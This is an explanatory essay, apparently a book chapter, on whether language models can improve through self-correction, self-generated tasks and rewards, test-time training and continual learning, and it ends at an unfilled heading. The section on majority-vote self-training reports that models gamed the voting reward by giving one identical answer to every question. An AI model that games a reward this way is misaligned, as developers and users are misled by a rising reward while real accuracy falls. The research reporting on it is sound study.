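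Better criticism helped. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on the AIME with detailed feedback, about 27 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. This matches the Blocksworld result in the GPT-4 experiment but not the results for the other three puzzles, so criticism can evidently help more than an extra try. But the models often stuck with their first ideas. Ten rounds are more than enough to rule out the options in a multiple-choice question one by one, yet the models often went back to an option they had already been told was wrong.

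Jiang and colleagues looked for a cause but didn't find one. Neither the models' confidence, the topic's familiarity, nor the number of reasoning steps predicted which mistakes would persist. Different models got stuck on different questions. Having the model write 25 answers and discarding any it had already tried improved the results, but not enough to reach the ceiling. Self-conditioning on earlier wrong answers in the context may be part of the problem. But it hardly affected reasoning models in the adding task, and Claude 3.7 with extended thinking still fell short in this study.

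Writing more doesn't necessarily help a model use the feedback. In *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026), small models, including some trained to reason, revised their work after seeing the correct answer. Beyond a certain length, longer revisions were associated with lower accuracy.

### What changed with reasoning models

Reasoning models check their work before they answer, so asking them to check again should add less. Measurements by Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, fit this expectation. The researchers asked five models to answer, then to review and revise their answers without outside help. One task was SAT, in which the model must choose true or false for each variable so that a logical formula comes out true. Checking a proposed answer only requires going through the formula one part at a time.

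On SAT, Mistral Large improved from 35% to 65%, Claude Haiku 4.5 from 76% to 94%, and DeepSeek V3.1 from 79% to 93%. None of the five models changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. GPT-4 had rejected nearly every correct graph colouring, which is just as simple to check, so models seem to have become much better at this kind of checking since 2023.

Gemini Pro, a reasoning model and the strongest of the five, had less room to improve. The study used Gemini 3 Pro Preview for the first three rows below and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro for the last. BBEH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-level questions.

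| Gemini Pro | First answer right | Right after revision | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 97.0% | 100% | 3.0% | 0% |
| BBEH, open answers | 80.9% | 82.3% | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 84.0% | 85.1% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 34.2% | 35.4% | 10.6% | 9.3% |

In the last row, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about a fifth of its answers from right to wrong or the reverse, but gained only 1.2 points overall, a difference that could be due to chance. Many of these questions depend on specialist knowledge, so the near-zero gap on factual questions would suggest a small gain here.

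Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with spending the same amount of computing on separate answers, a comparison that Huang and colleagues had shown to be important. Some of the gains may therefore come from more computing. Revision can also make results worse when no answer is clearly right. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

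Outside checks can also teach a reasoning model to check its own work. R1-Zero learned to do this during training, when a program graded its answers. This kind of self-correction needs no outside checks after training, although the training itself required a great many. It should be most reliable on problems like those used in training.

A tool can supply facts that reflection can't, such as whether the Dieppe ferry takes trucks. How much a tool helps depends on what it reports, as Göbel, Lorang and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation*. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 102 Blocksworld problems in two set-ups, each with a limit of three minutes per problem. In one, the model wrote a whole plan and a program checked it. If the plan failed, the model started afresh without learning why. In the other, the model took one action at a time in a simulator,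 saw the resulting state, and could go back to the start at any time.

The model solved 65 problems by writing whole plans and 68 by going step by step. With one run per problem, a difference of three could easily be luck. The step-by-step method also used 5.7 times as many tokens per solution. The step-by-step agent gave up on six problems because it judged them unsolvable, but the same model had solved four of them by writing whole plans.

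Göbel and colleagues attribute the small gain to the simulator's limited feedback. The simulator confirmed that an action was legal and showed where the blocks were, but the model still had to judge whether it was getting closer to the goal. A coding agent, by contrast, can learn from a failing software test that something is wrong and often where. This explanation is plausible, and the mistaken surrenders support it. But the gain could also be small because the whole-plan method already had a sound checker and could keep guessing, which in the GPT-4 experiment often helped as much as detailed criticism. The time limit may also have hurt the slower method, which ran out of time on 28 problems. The researchers suggest that the simulator include an estimate of the distance to the goal in each reply, which would test their explanation directly.

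Letting a model act and observe therefore does not guarantee that it will correct itself. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* examined several claims, including that agents correct their own errors, using tasks in ordinary language that each had a hidden formal model behind them. It found little evidence that prompting strategies or agent design make these systems competent planners.

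## Can models train on tasks and rewards they make themselves?

If a model can tell some of its right answers from its wrong ones, it could improve by training on its own judgments. A model that could do this indefinitely would refute the feedback thesis, because it would keep learning after people stopped supplying tasks and answers. But Song and colleagues' models gained almost nothing more after two or three rounds. Since 2025, other researchers have tried this with reinforcement learning. Some replace the answer key with a vote among the model's own answers, and others also let the model write the questions.

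### A vote in place of an answer key

Test-time reinforcement learning trains a model on a test's questions without showing it the answers. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model write 64 answers to each question and treated the most common one as correct. They then trained the model with GRPO, rewarding answers that matched the most common one.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion weights, rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the AIME 2024 problems. A model that already had reasoning training rose from 51.7% to 69.2%. Training on one benchmark also raised scores on others, so the first model's gains didn't come only from settling on answers to particular questions. The method helped much less on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where six models' results ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 4.9.

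Whether a vote helps depends on how the model's wrong answers are spread. Suppose two puzzles each ask for the smallest number of steps that will deliver some parcels, and the model gets each one right 40% of the time. On the first, it spreads its wrong answers evenly over six different numbers, so the right answer wins the vote. On the second, the other 60% of its answers all contain the same mistake, so the mistake wins. If each round of training doubles the odds of the winning answer, this happens:

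| Round | First puzzle right | Second puzzle right | Average accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| 1 | 57% | 25% | 41% | 66% |
| 2 | 73% | 14% | 44% | 79% |
| 3 | 84% | 8% | 46% | 88% |
| 4 | 91% | 4% | 48% | 94% |

Judging by the reward, the model has almost mastered both puzzles, but it has learned one and unlearned the other. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle, in which a popular wrong answer takes a larger share of the vote each round, and proposes using tools to check answers. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the right answer is often not the most common one on complex tasks. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes rewarding the most common answer only when agreement is strong. That helps when the vote is close to random, but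 a threshold of 50% would discard the correct label for the first puzzle and keep the wrong one for the second.

Zuo and colleagues' explanation for why their method worked even on questions too hard for the model is that its wrong answers varied widely. On AIME 2024, the winning answer, which served as the label, was initially right for only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Most wrong answers differed from the wrong label and so correctly earned no reward. But training can still reinforce wrong answers when most rewards are correct. If all eight answers to a question are wrong and two match the label, six of the eight rewards are correct, but training makes only the two matching answers more likely.

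Some of the improvement probably has little to do with reasoning. On the easiest problems in one benchmark, a model with 1.5 billion weights improved from 25.9% to 71.2%, while its average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. Responses were limited to 3,072 tokens, so the untrained model may often have reached the limit before giving an answer. Training on a vote can correct this, because a response without an answer can't match the winning one. On the hardest problems, the same model improved much less, from 22.3% to 39.2%.

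### When agreement replaces accuracy

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested whether such training can continue. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of competition problems, once using a majority vote over 32 answers and once using the real answers, then tested it on three other competitions.

Early in training, the model trained on the vote did about as well as the one trained on the real answers. At its best, it roughly doubled its original score on all three sets, and on two of them it matched the other model's best result. On the third and hardest, DAPO (17,398 problems), it reached about 75% of the other model's final score. Its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the model trained on the real answers kept improving slowly.

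The reward jumped just as the accuracy fell. When Shafayat and colleagues read the model's output, they found almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every question. A model that answers "12" to everything earns the full reward under the voting rule because its answers always match each other, but it would earn almost no reward if graded against an answer key.

Training on a small test set avoided the collapse. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model soon gave the same answer each time it attempted a given problem. All the rewards for that problem were then equal, so training had no further effect. This may also explain why Zuo and colleagues, who trained on similar benchmarks, saw steady results. Training on a large supply of new problems keeps pushing the model towards agreement among its attempts, which is easier to reach by giving every problem the same answer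 than by solving each one.

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- **Stopping early.** Accuracy peaked at about the same step on every test, so 1% of the DAPO problems, with their answers, was enough to find the right moment.
- **Fixed labels.** The original model voted once, before training, and those labels stayed in place. Training was much more stable and the results were about as good.
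- **Easier problems.** Training on the easiest third of DAPO held off the collapse for three passes through the data. The model reached about the same level as one trained on all of DAPO with real answers.

Stopping early requires some human answers. Fixed labels and easier problems don't, but fixed labels can't improve as the model does, and a model restricted to easy problems never practises the ones it most needs to learn. Researchers also still lack a general theory of when these votes are reliable, as *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* pointed out in November 2026.

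### Absolute Zero: tasks that Python can check

People wrote the questions in all these experiments. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) let the model write its own and used Python to check the answers. Each task consists of a program, an input and an output. For example, a program might double every number in a list and drop any result above 10. Given the input 3, 6, 4, it would output 6, 8. One of the three parts is hidden, and the model has to predict the output, find an input that would produce it, or write a program that fits example inputs and outputs.

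One cycle for an output puzzle goes like this:

1. The model reads some of its earlier tasks and writes a program and an input that differ from them.
2. Python runs the program. If it fails, the task is invalid. Otherwise the result becomes the correct answer.
3. The same model tries to predict the output several times, and Python compares each prediction with the real result.
4. A correct prediction earns a reward of 1. The task itself earns a reward that depends on $\bar r$, the share of predictions that were right:

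$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \bar r=0 \text{ or } \bar r=1\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights using both rewards, and the cycle starts again.

A task the model solves in two of eight attempts gets a reward of 0.75, and one it solves in seven gets 0.125. Impossible and trivial tasks get no reward.

With this method, coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points on average. Although all the practice was in code, two 7-billion-weight models also gained 10.9 and 15.2 points in mathematics. Their combined score in the two subjects beat the best earlier models by 1.8 points, though some of those had trained on tens of thousands of human-selected problems. A Llama model trained this way sometimes wrote reasoning that worried the researchers, who called it an "uh-oh moment".

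Zhao and colleagues compare their method to AlphaZero, and Python serves much the same purpose as the rules of chess. It computes the answer independently, so the model can't earn a reward by agreeing with its own mistake. But AlphaZero started from random weights, whereas these models had already learned to program from human text. The larger models gained more, which suggests that the method depends on what the model learned in pretraining. Running a program also doesn't show whether the task is worth learning from. A program that multiplies two long numbers might be just hard enough to earn a good reward and still teach the model very little.

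### R-Zero: no outside check

R-Zero, another system from 2025, also lets a model set its own tasks but has no program to check the answers. It starts with two copies of a pretrained model, one to write questions and one to solve them. Wang and colleagues, in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, describe a cycle with these steps:

1. The question-writer produces a batch of questions from a fixed prompt.
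2. The solver answers each question several times. The most common answer becomes the label, and $\hat p$ is the share of answers that agree with it.
3. The question-writer earns $1-2\,|\hat p-\tfrac12|$ for each question, minus a penalty if the batch contains many similar ones. Training then updates its weights.
4. The updated question-writer produces a larger set, and the system keeps the questions on which about half of the solver's answers agree.
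5. The solver trains on these questions and earns a reward of 1 whenever it matches the majority.

The reward is 1 if half of the answers agree, 0.4 if 80% do, and 0 if they all do. This favours questions of medium difficulty, but also unreliable labels. When only half of the answers agree and the others share a different answer, the label is little better than a random choice between the two. An ambiguous question can split the answers as a difficult one can, so the question-writer could get the full reward for a question with no right answer. In Absolute Zero, by contrast, a success rate of 50% means that half of the predictions were correct.

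R-Zero still produced clear gains. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, ran it on two Qwen3 base models and tested them on nine benchmarks in mathematics and general reasoning. The average score rose from 41.9% to 48.2% for the 4-billion-weight model and from 49.9% to 53.7% for the 8-billion-weight model. But they report that both R-Zero and Absolute Zero often level off quickly and may then get worse. Several of them had also worked on R-Zero, which makes their criticism of it more credible. Even a system with a sound checker can therefore stop improving, because it can run out of useful tasks.

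### Why later rounds stop helping

Wang and colleagues ran R-Zero for 15 rounds with a 4-billion-weight model. Its accuracy peaked at round 4, held up for a while, and declined from round 9. To find out why, they measured how much each round added to the one before. They trained a small language model on the questions and answers of round $t-1$ and then compared how well it predicted the text of the two rounds:

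$$C_t=\bar\ell(\mathcal D_t)-\bar\ell(\mathcal D_{t-1})$$

Here $\mathcal D_t$ is the text from round $t$, and $\bar\ell$ is the small model's average penalty per token, the same $-\log p$ as in pretraining. If the penalty is 1.2 on the old text and 1.5 on the new, the gain is 0.3. If the new text is as easy to predict as the old, the gain is zero and the model is mostly repeating what it has already practised.

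In the R-Zero run, the gain reached zero at round 3, one round before accuracy peaked and six before it began to fall. Four better-known measures, including the variety of wording and the spread of the rewards, gave no such warning. Wang and colleagues propose stopping when the gain stays below a tenth of its first value for two rounds in a row. This rule would probably have stopped R-Zero near its peak without any human answers. But the gain measures whether text is new, not whether it is correct, so a question-writer that kept producing new kinds of nonsense would still seem to be making progress.

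Other runs reached their limits just as early. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026), two mathematics models trained repeatedly on labels they had produced themselves. By the third round, the smaller one had improved from 37.1% to 40.3% and the larger one from 45.3% to 50.6%. Further rounds improved the models little or made them worse.

One cause is loss of variety. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026) points out that R-Zero's penalty for similar questions compares their words. The penalty may catch two questions about how long a truck takes to get from Paris to Calais, but miss one that needs the same calculation for a cyclist in Norway. It also compares questions only within a single batch, so the model writing them can return to the same few topics in every round.

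Mishra's system, Prism, compares meanings instead. It uses about 12,500 existing mathematics problems to divide the subject into 128 regions, and keeps a running count $n_c$ of the questions in each. It then multiplies a question's reward for suitable difficulty by

$$1+5\,e^{-n_c/\bar n}$$

where $\bar n$ is the average count. The factor is 6 for a region that the model has never visited, 2.8 for an average one, and 1.2 for one with three times the average count. Prism did better than five other self-training systems on six of seven mathematics benchmarks, and beat R-Zero by 4.0 points on one of them. Not all of this is necessarily due to variety. Prism also gives its highest difficulty reward when 75% of the answers agree, compared with 50% in R-Zero, which should make its labels more reliable.

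Models write a fairly narrow range of questions even before any such training. Yu, Mou and colleagues asked several models for 1,000 questions each and estimated how many distinct kinds each had produced. DeepSeek-V4 produced about 12 and GPT-5.5 about 11. When the researchers gave a question-writer 175 seed tasks, the number rose to 29 with the best of four methods, more than the 20 kinds in the seed set. A small amount of outside material can evidently lead a model to write about topics that it could have covered but wouldn't have on its own.

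### Model collapse

In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described a related problem, which they called model collapse, in models that train on text from earlier models without any reward. If each generation learns only from the previous one's output, unusual material disappears first and the text becomes less and less varied.

For example, say one sentence in 1,000 mentions a small ferry from Dieppe. A model learns this frequency perfectly and writes 1,000 sentences for its successor. The chance that none of them mentions the ferry is $0.999^{1000}$, or 37%. If that happens, the successor never learns about the ferry, and neither does any model trained on the successor's text.

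Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that this happens because each generation's data replaces the last. If the real data stays and the new data is added to it, they found, models don't collapse. A simple case shows why. Suppose each generation estimates the average weight of a parcel from a sample, then generates an equally large sample for the next generation. Let $s^2$ be the average squared error that one sample introduces. When each sample replaces the last, the errors add up:

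$$s^2+s^2+s^2+\dots$$

After ten generations the total is $10s^2$. When all the samples stay in use, the tenth is only a tenth of the data, so it shifts the estimate by only a tenth as much and adds a hundredth as much squared error:

$$s^2\left(1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\dots+\tfrac1{100}\right)\approx1.55\,s^2$$

This sum never exceeds $1.65s^2$, no matter how many generations follow. The real data therefore limits the damage even after it becomes a small share of the total.

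It isn't clear how far either result applies to the loops in this section. Shafayat and colleagues call this an open question, because reinforcement learning rewards some of the model's output over the rest instead of simply copying it. In the collapse they observed, the model lost accuracy because training rewarded the wrong thing, and keeping old text would not have corrected that. R-Zero's shrinking range of questions looks more like the collapse that Shumailov described, and some real data might help there.

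### A few thousand human examples

Yu, Liang and colleagues tested this with R-Few, a version of R-Zero that uses a small amount of human data. They used 1% or 5% (about 2,300 or 11,600 examples) of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions and answers from the web. The question-writer is given zero to five of these examples, picked at random, before it writes each question. The solver trains on a mix of human and generated questions that it answers correctly 30% to 70% of the time, with more weight on the human ones.

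| Average over nine benchmarks | 4 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | 48.2% | 53.7% |
| R-Few with 1% of the examples | 49.9% | 55.1% |
| R-Few with 5% | 50.7% | 56.7% |
| SPICE | 51.4% | 55.4% |
| General-Reasoner, trained on all the examples | 54.3% | 56.0% |

With 8 billion weights, R-Few roughly matched a model trained on 20 times as many human examples, but with 4 billion it remained well behind. SPICE, which writes its questions from a large collection of documents and takes the answers from the same documents, did better than R-Few on the smaller model and slightly worse than the 5% version of R-Few on the larger one. Both systems get new information from outside the model without needing a person to mark their answers. R-Few's human examples made it level off later than R-Zero but did not prevent the plateau.

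### Learning without right answers

A vote works only when answers can match exactly. Two good wedding plans will never be identical, so systems for open-ended tasks often use a language model as the judge. These judges are easy to mislead. Yu, Mou and colleagues tested several on 150 cases designed to expose a preference for length, formatting or tone. GPT-5.1 chose the better answer 54% of the time, barely above chance. When it had a list of explicit criteria, it chose the better answer 75% of the time.

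Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, do without a judge. One model writes a question $q$ and a hint $h$. A second model answers the question without the hint, and the system then measures how much less likely that answer becomes once the model has read the hint:

$$\delta=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\log\pi(a_t\mid q,a_{<t})-\log\pi(a_t\mid q,h,a_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $a_1,\dots,a_T$ are the tokens of the original answer. If the hint typically halves the probability of each token, $\delta$ is 0.69. The question-writer's reward increases with $\delta$, minus penalties for long hints and repeated questions. The second model then answers again with the hint, and training makes it prefer the new answer to the old one. This is meant to teach it to write such answers without the hint.

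Huang, Liu and colleagues report gains of up to 3.7 points on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended requests, and 5.2 on AIME 2025. The method's weakness is that $\delta$ measures how much an answer changes, not whether it improves. A hint that the Dieppe ferry takes trucks could lead a model to abandon a correct route, and training would then reinforce the mistake. To limit extreme changes, the system discards the half of the answer pairs with the largest $\delta$. The team also proved that an idealised version of the method improves, but the proof assumes that the hinted answers are usually better.

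*J-Zero*, by Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), uses a judge and trains it along with the other two models. In each round, the question-writer learns to produce questions on which the solver gets low marks, and the solver learns to raise its marks. The judge then trains on pairs of answers whose order the researchers assume in advance:

- The solver's answer should beat the question-writer's, because only the solver has trained to answer questions.
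- An answer that the models assemble from smaller subtasks should beat one that the solver writes in a single attempt.

The second kind of pair is meant to give the judge examples of answers better than the solver can yet write on its own. Chu and colleagues checked these assumptions with an outside model, Claude Opus 4.8. It picked the solver's answer over the question-writer's in 88% of cases at first and about 66% later. It picked the assembled answer in only 21% of cases in the first round, so most of that round's labels for the second kind of pair were probably wrong. That share passed 50% in round 4 and later reached 70% to 80%.

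J-Zero nevertheless improved for all ten rounds that the team ran. These are the results for a model with 4 billion weights:

| | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.9 | 9.6 | – |
| G-Zero | 47.4 | 10.9 | Peaked at round 2 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 | Peaked at round 2 |
| J-Zero with a fixed judge | 52.7 | 16.4 | Levelled off after round 3 |
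| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 | Still improving at round 10 |

This is the best evidence so far that such a loop can keep going, and the comparison with a fixed judge shows that training the judge helped. But the fixed judge alone produced 82% of the gain on checkable tasks and 60% on open-ended ones. That judge was an existing reward model built for scoring answers, and neither R-Zero nor G-Zero had anything like it, so J-Zero's lead over them is partly due to a better starting point. Its models also had at most 8 billion weights and no reasoning training, so larger systems might behave differently.

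### What people still supplied

All these systems began with a model pretrained on human text. The table shows what people contributed after that:

| System | Further training data | Tasks | Reward or check | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTRL | None | Existing test questions | The model's vote | The team set the number of passes |
| Shafayat and colleagues | None | Existing competition problems | The model's vote | The team, with some human answers for early stopping |
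| Absolute Zero | None | The model wrote them; people chose the three types | Python | The team |
| R-Zero | None | The model wrote them from a human prompt | The model's vote | The team |
| R-Few | 2,300 or 11,600 examples | The model wrote most, guided by the examples | The model's vote, plus the examples | The team |
| G-Zero | None | The model wrote them from a human prompt | The effect of the model's own hints | The team |
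| J-Zero | None for the solver | The model wrote them from a human prompt | An existing reward model, trained further in the loop | Benchmark scores |

The last column matters more here than it would for AlphaZero, whose team didn't have to stop training before performance fell. Chu and colleagues stopped each method once its average benchmark score began to fall, and kept the version from just before. The benchmarks with checkable answers use human answer keys, so the choice of which version of a "zero-data" model to keep still depended on human answers. If Javed's engineers went on holiday during a run of R-Zero, it would keep writing questions and rewarding itself, but by round 15 the model would be worse than it was at round 4.

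## Can a model keep learning after it is released?

R-Zero and similar systems do all their learning before anyone uses the model. After release the weights normally stay fixed, so a model that mishandles a delivery on Monday has the same weights on Tuesday. Developers could keep training the model after release, but they would run into two well-known problems.

### Why developers freeze the weights

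When a network trains on something new, it tends to lose what it knew before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and a model with two weights is enough to show it. Suppose the model estimates how many hours a truck needs for 100 kilometres:

$$\text{hours}=w+v\,m$$

Here $m$ is 0 on a motorway, where the right answer is one hour, and 1 on a mountain road, where the right answer is two hours. Both weights start at zero. Training on motorways raises $w$ to 1 and leaves $v$ at 0. If the model then trains only on mountain roads, both weights affect the estimate equally, so training raises them by the same amount until they add up to 2.

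| Training | $w$ | $v$ | Motorway estimate | Mountain estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways only | 1 | 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Motorways, then mountain roads | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 hours | 2 hours |
| Motorways, then a mixture of both | 1 | 1 | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| Motorways, then mountain roads with $w$ held fixed | 1 | 1 | 1 hour | 2 hours |

The model had room for both answers. It lost the old one because nothing in the new training penalised mistakes about motorways.

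Developers use versions of both remedies in the table. They can mix old examples with the new ones, which makes each update expensive, or they can freeze the old weights and train a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook. Sticky notes work for small changes, but turning the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual would take a great many of them. The article also gives a safety reason for freezing the weights. If every user's feedback changed them, malicious users could teach the model to be racist.

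Sutton thinks the right algorithm would prevent forgetting. He told Sequoia Capital that every weight should have its own step size, which the network learns along with the weights. Most weights would then hardly move when a new example came in. In the truck example, $w$ would stay near 1 and $v$ would change to fit the new example.

The other problem is loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually gets worse at learning new things. A network starts with random weights, so its units (its basic computing elements) respond in many different ways, and training can build on the useful responses. Sutton says ordinary training uses up this variety. His group's remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps replacing units that contribute little with new ones that have random weights.

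In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Nature, 2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Sutton, tested whether a neural network can keep learning new tasks. They trained an image classifier on thousands of tasks in a row, each requiring it to tell two kinds of object apart. With ordinary training, accuracy fell from about 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, roughly the same as a simple linear model. With continual backpropagation, the network kept learning new tasks well.

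This is good evidence about plasticity in small networks, but it is far from a solution for language models. The classifier was far smaller than a language model and had a labelled answer for every image. The test also measured only how well the network learned its current task, not how much it retained of earlier ones. A language model that learned from its users would need to do both.

### Patel's saxophone lesson

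In June 2025, Patel argued that the lack of continual learning is a "huge huge problem" for language models as workers, and that nobody would solve it within the next few years. He asked readers to imagine teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes instructions based on what went wrong. The next student has to read them and play the piece perfectly. No written instructions would be good enough, because people learn the saxophone by playing, listening and adjusting.

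Patel thinks employees become valuable by learning from their own failures over months. A language model may do better than a new employee on the first day, but it won't improve with practice.

Two people at Anthropic were more optimistic. According to Transformer, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems". The researcher Sholto Douglas predicted that continual learning would get "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Anthropic may have had unpublished results to go on, but it also sells language models. It is also hard to test whether a solution is "satisfying".

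Others doubt that the gap matters so much. The researcher Nathan Lambert expects that simply scaling up today's systems will produce learning indistinguishable from people's. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks language models would transform the world even if they never learned continually. Whether they are right depends largely on how much a model can do with its context and a set of notes.

### Notes instead of new weights

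If the driver at Calais tells her assistant that the Dieppe ferry has no room for trucks, the assistant can save the correction to a file and look it up next week. Transformer compares this to the film *Memento*, whose hero tattoos clues on his body because he can't form new memories.

A model recalls a single fact better from a note in its context than from crude training. In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, Saka (2026) found that recall was 80% when the facts were in the context. When Saka instead trained the models to predict the text of the facts, recall was 30%, because the models had mostly memorised the format of the training text. The training also lowered their scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, by 36 to 38 points.

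Notes have two weaknesses, though. The model has to find the right note and recognise that it applies, and some skills, such as playing the saxophone, are hard to write down. A fair test would be to put an agent in an unfamiliar environment without instructions and see how far it gets with notes alone.

### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, comes close to such a test. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes it as challenging agents to adapt on the fly to new interactive environments. These are small two-dimensional puzzle games, all of which people can solve. The agent gets no rules and no stated goal, so it has to try actions, watch what changes, and work out what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and what the agent learns on the early levels helps on later ones.

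The scoring rewards efficiency as well as success. When the benchmark came out, an agent's score on a level it completed was

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{\text{actions a person needs}}{\text{actions the agent needs}}\right)^2$$

An agent that needs twice as many actions as a person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%, so finding the solution by trying everything lowers the score. The score is therefore not the share of games solved. A score of 62.7% could come from an agent that completes every level with about 26% more actions than a person, or from one that matches people on some levels and fails the rest.

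In March, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7%, at a cost of $26,000. Better models explain some of this rise, but scores also depend heavily on the harness, the program around the model that controls what it sees and can remember.

OpenAI had shown this in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a harness that let the model keep its earlier reasoning and condensed the context when it grew too long. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI was testing its own model and chose which game to show, but the comparison is still informative because the weights were the same with and without the harness.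 The model could already work out the game if it kept track of what it had found.

Astra's September results suggest the same thing. It scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it selects, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own context management. The news site EconoTimes was still reporting both scores on 28 October. The lower score is fairer for comparing companies because every model gets the same harness, but the higher one better shows what a well-designed memory can do.

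This meets several of Sutton's conditions for learning. The agent has a goal, its actions have consequences, and it observes them. For example, it can expect a button to move a block, see that nothing happens, and change its plan. Sutton's paper with Silver defines learning broadly enough to include adaptation in the context, and by that definition Astra learned these games.

By the stricter standard of Javed's later interviews, Astra did not learn, because no weights changed. He told Sequoia Capital that new context changes the model's state, and the model then responds in ways it had already learned. If a fresh copy of Astra started the same game without the notes, it would have to discover everything again.

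The games are also small enough for a set of notes to cover everything that matters. A company's clients, software and unwritten habits are too much for notes to cover, which is the kind of situation the big world hypothesis describes. To test the learning that a company would require, researchers could give an agent 100 different games in a row and see whether it explores the last one better because of the other 99. ARC-AGI-3 scores each game by itself, so even a score of 99.9% is little evidence that an agent can learn this way.

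### Changing the weights during use

A model can also train briefly while it is in use, which is called test-time training. In the simplest form, it trains on the text it is processing. Saka had models take one small training step after every 128 tokens of a long document, with access to only the last 2,048 tokens. In models with standard attention, which lets a model use earlier tokens directly, this reduced the standard measure of prediction error on the text that followed by 5% to 8%. One of these models predicted the text better than the same model did with fixed weights and access to the whole 32,000-token document.

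But the models had not learned the documents' contents. On eight benchmarks, cutting a document down to its last part lowered scores by 6 to 50 points, and training on the full document recovered none of the loss. Saka concludes that the updates captured style and vocabulary. They would help a model continue a murder mystery in the author's voice, but not identify the murderer.

Another method worked much better. Saka had two models make a series of judgments with a rule in their context, then trained them to make the same judgments without the rule. The models reached 83% and 88% accuracy this way, compared with 84% and 88% when they could read the rule, and their mathematics scores didn't change. So training can move a lesson from the context into the weights without obvious damage, at least when the lesson is a single rule and the model practises using it.

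SEAL, a system that Zweiger, Pari and colleagues introduced in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), lets the model decide what to practise. It works in a loop:

1. The model reads a passage and writes its own training material, for example a list of facts that follow from it.
2. A program trains an adapter on this material.
3. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
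4. Reinforcement learning rewards the kinds of training material that led to better answers.

After training on the passages alone, the model answered 33.5% of questions correctly, and SEAL raised this to 47.0%. SEAL's training material was slightly more useful than material written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. But SEAL didn't solve forgetting, and the model gradually got worse at questions about earlier passages as the researchers kept training it on new ones. SEAL also needs questions with known answers to learn what makes good training material, so people or documents still have to supply those questions and answers.

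*Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (Song, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes QueST, a method that avoids forgetting by returning the model to its original weights after each answer. For each question, the model writes five similar problems with solutions, trains an adapter on them for 10 to 40 steps, and then answers the original question. Across seven mathematics benchmarks, the average scores of six small models rose by 5.8 to 7.2 points.

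The new weights may account for little of the improvement. On one benchmark, QueST raised a model's score from 53.4% to 68.6%, but the model scored 66.6% with the self-written problems and no adapter, so the training added only two points. Some of the gains may also come from better formatting. On a science test with four options per question, QueST raised the same model's score from 22%, which is below the 25% expected from random guessing, to 47%. Five self-written problems seem unlikely to have taught it that much science.

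QueST resets the weights after every question, so what it learns from one question doesn't help it answer later ones. Song and colleagues would like to let the updates accumulate, but they warn that errors could build up and the model could drift. The same thing happened to models that trained on their own majority votes.

### The model that edited itself

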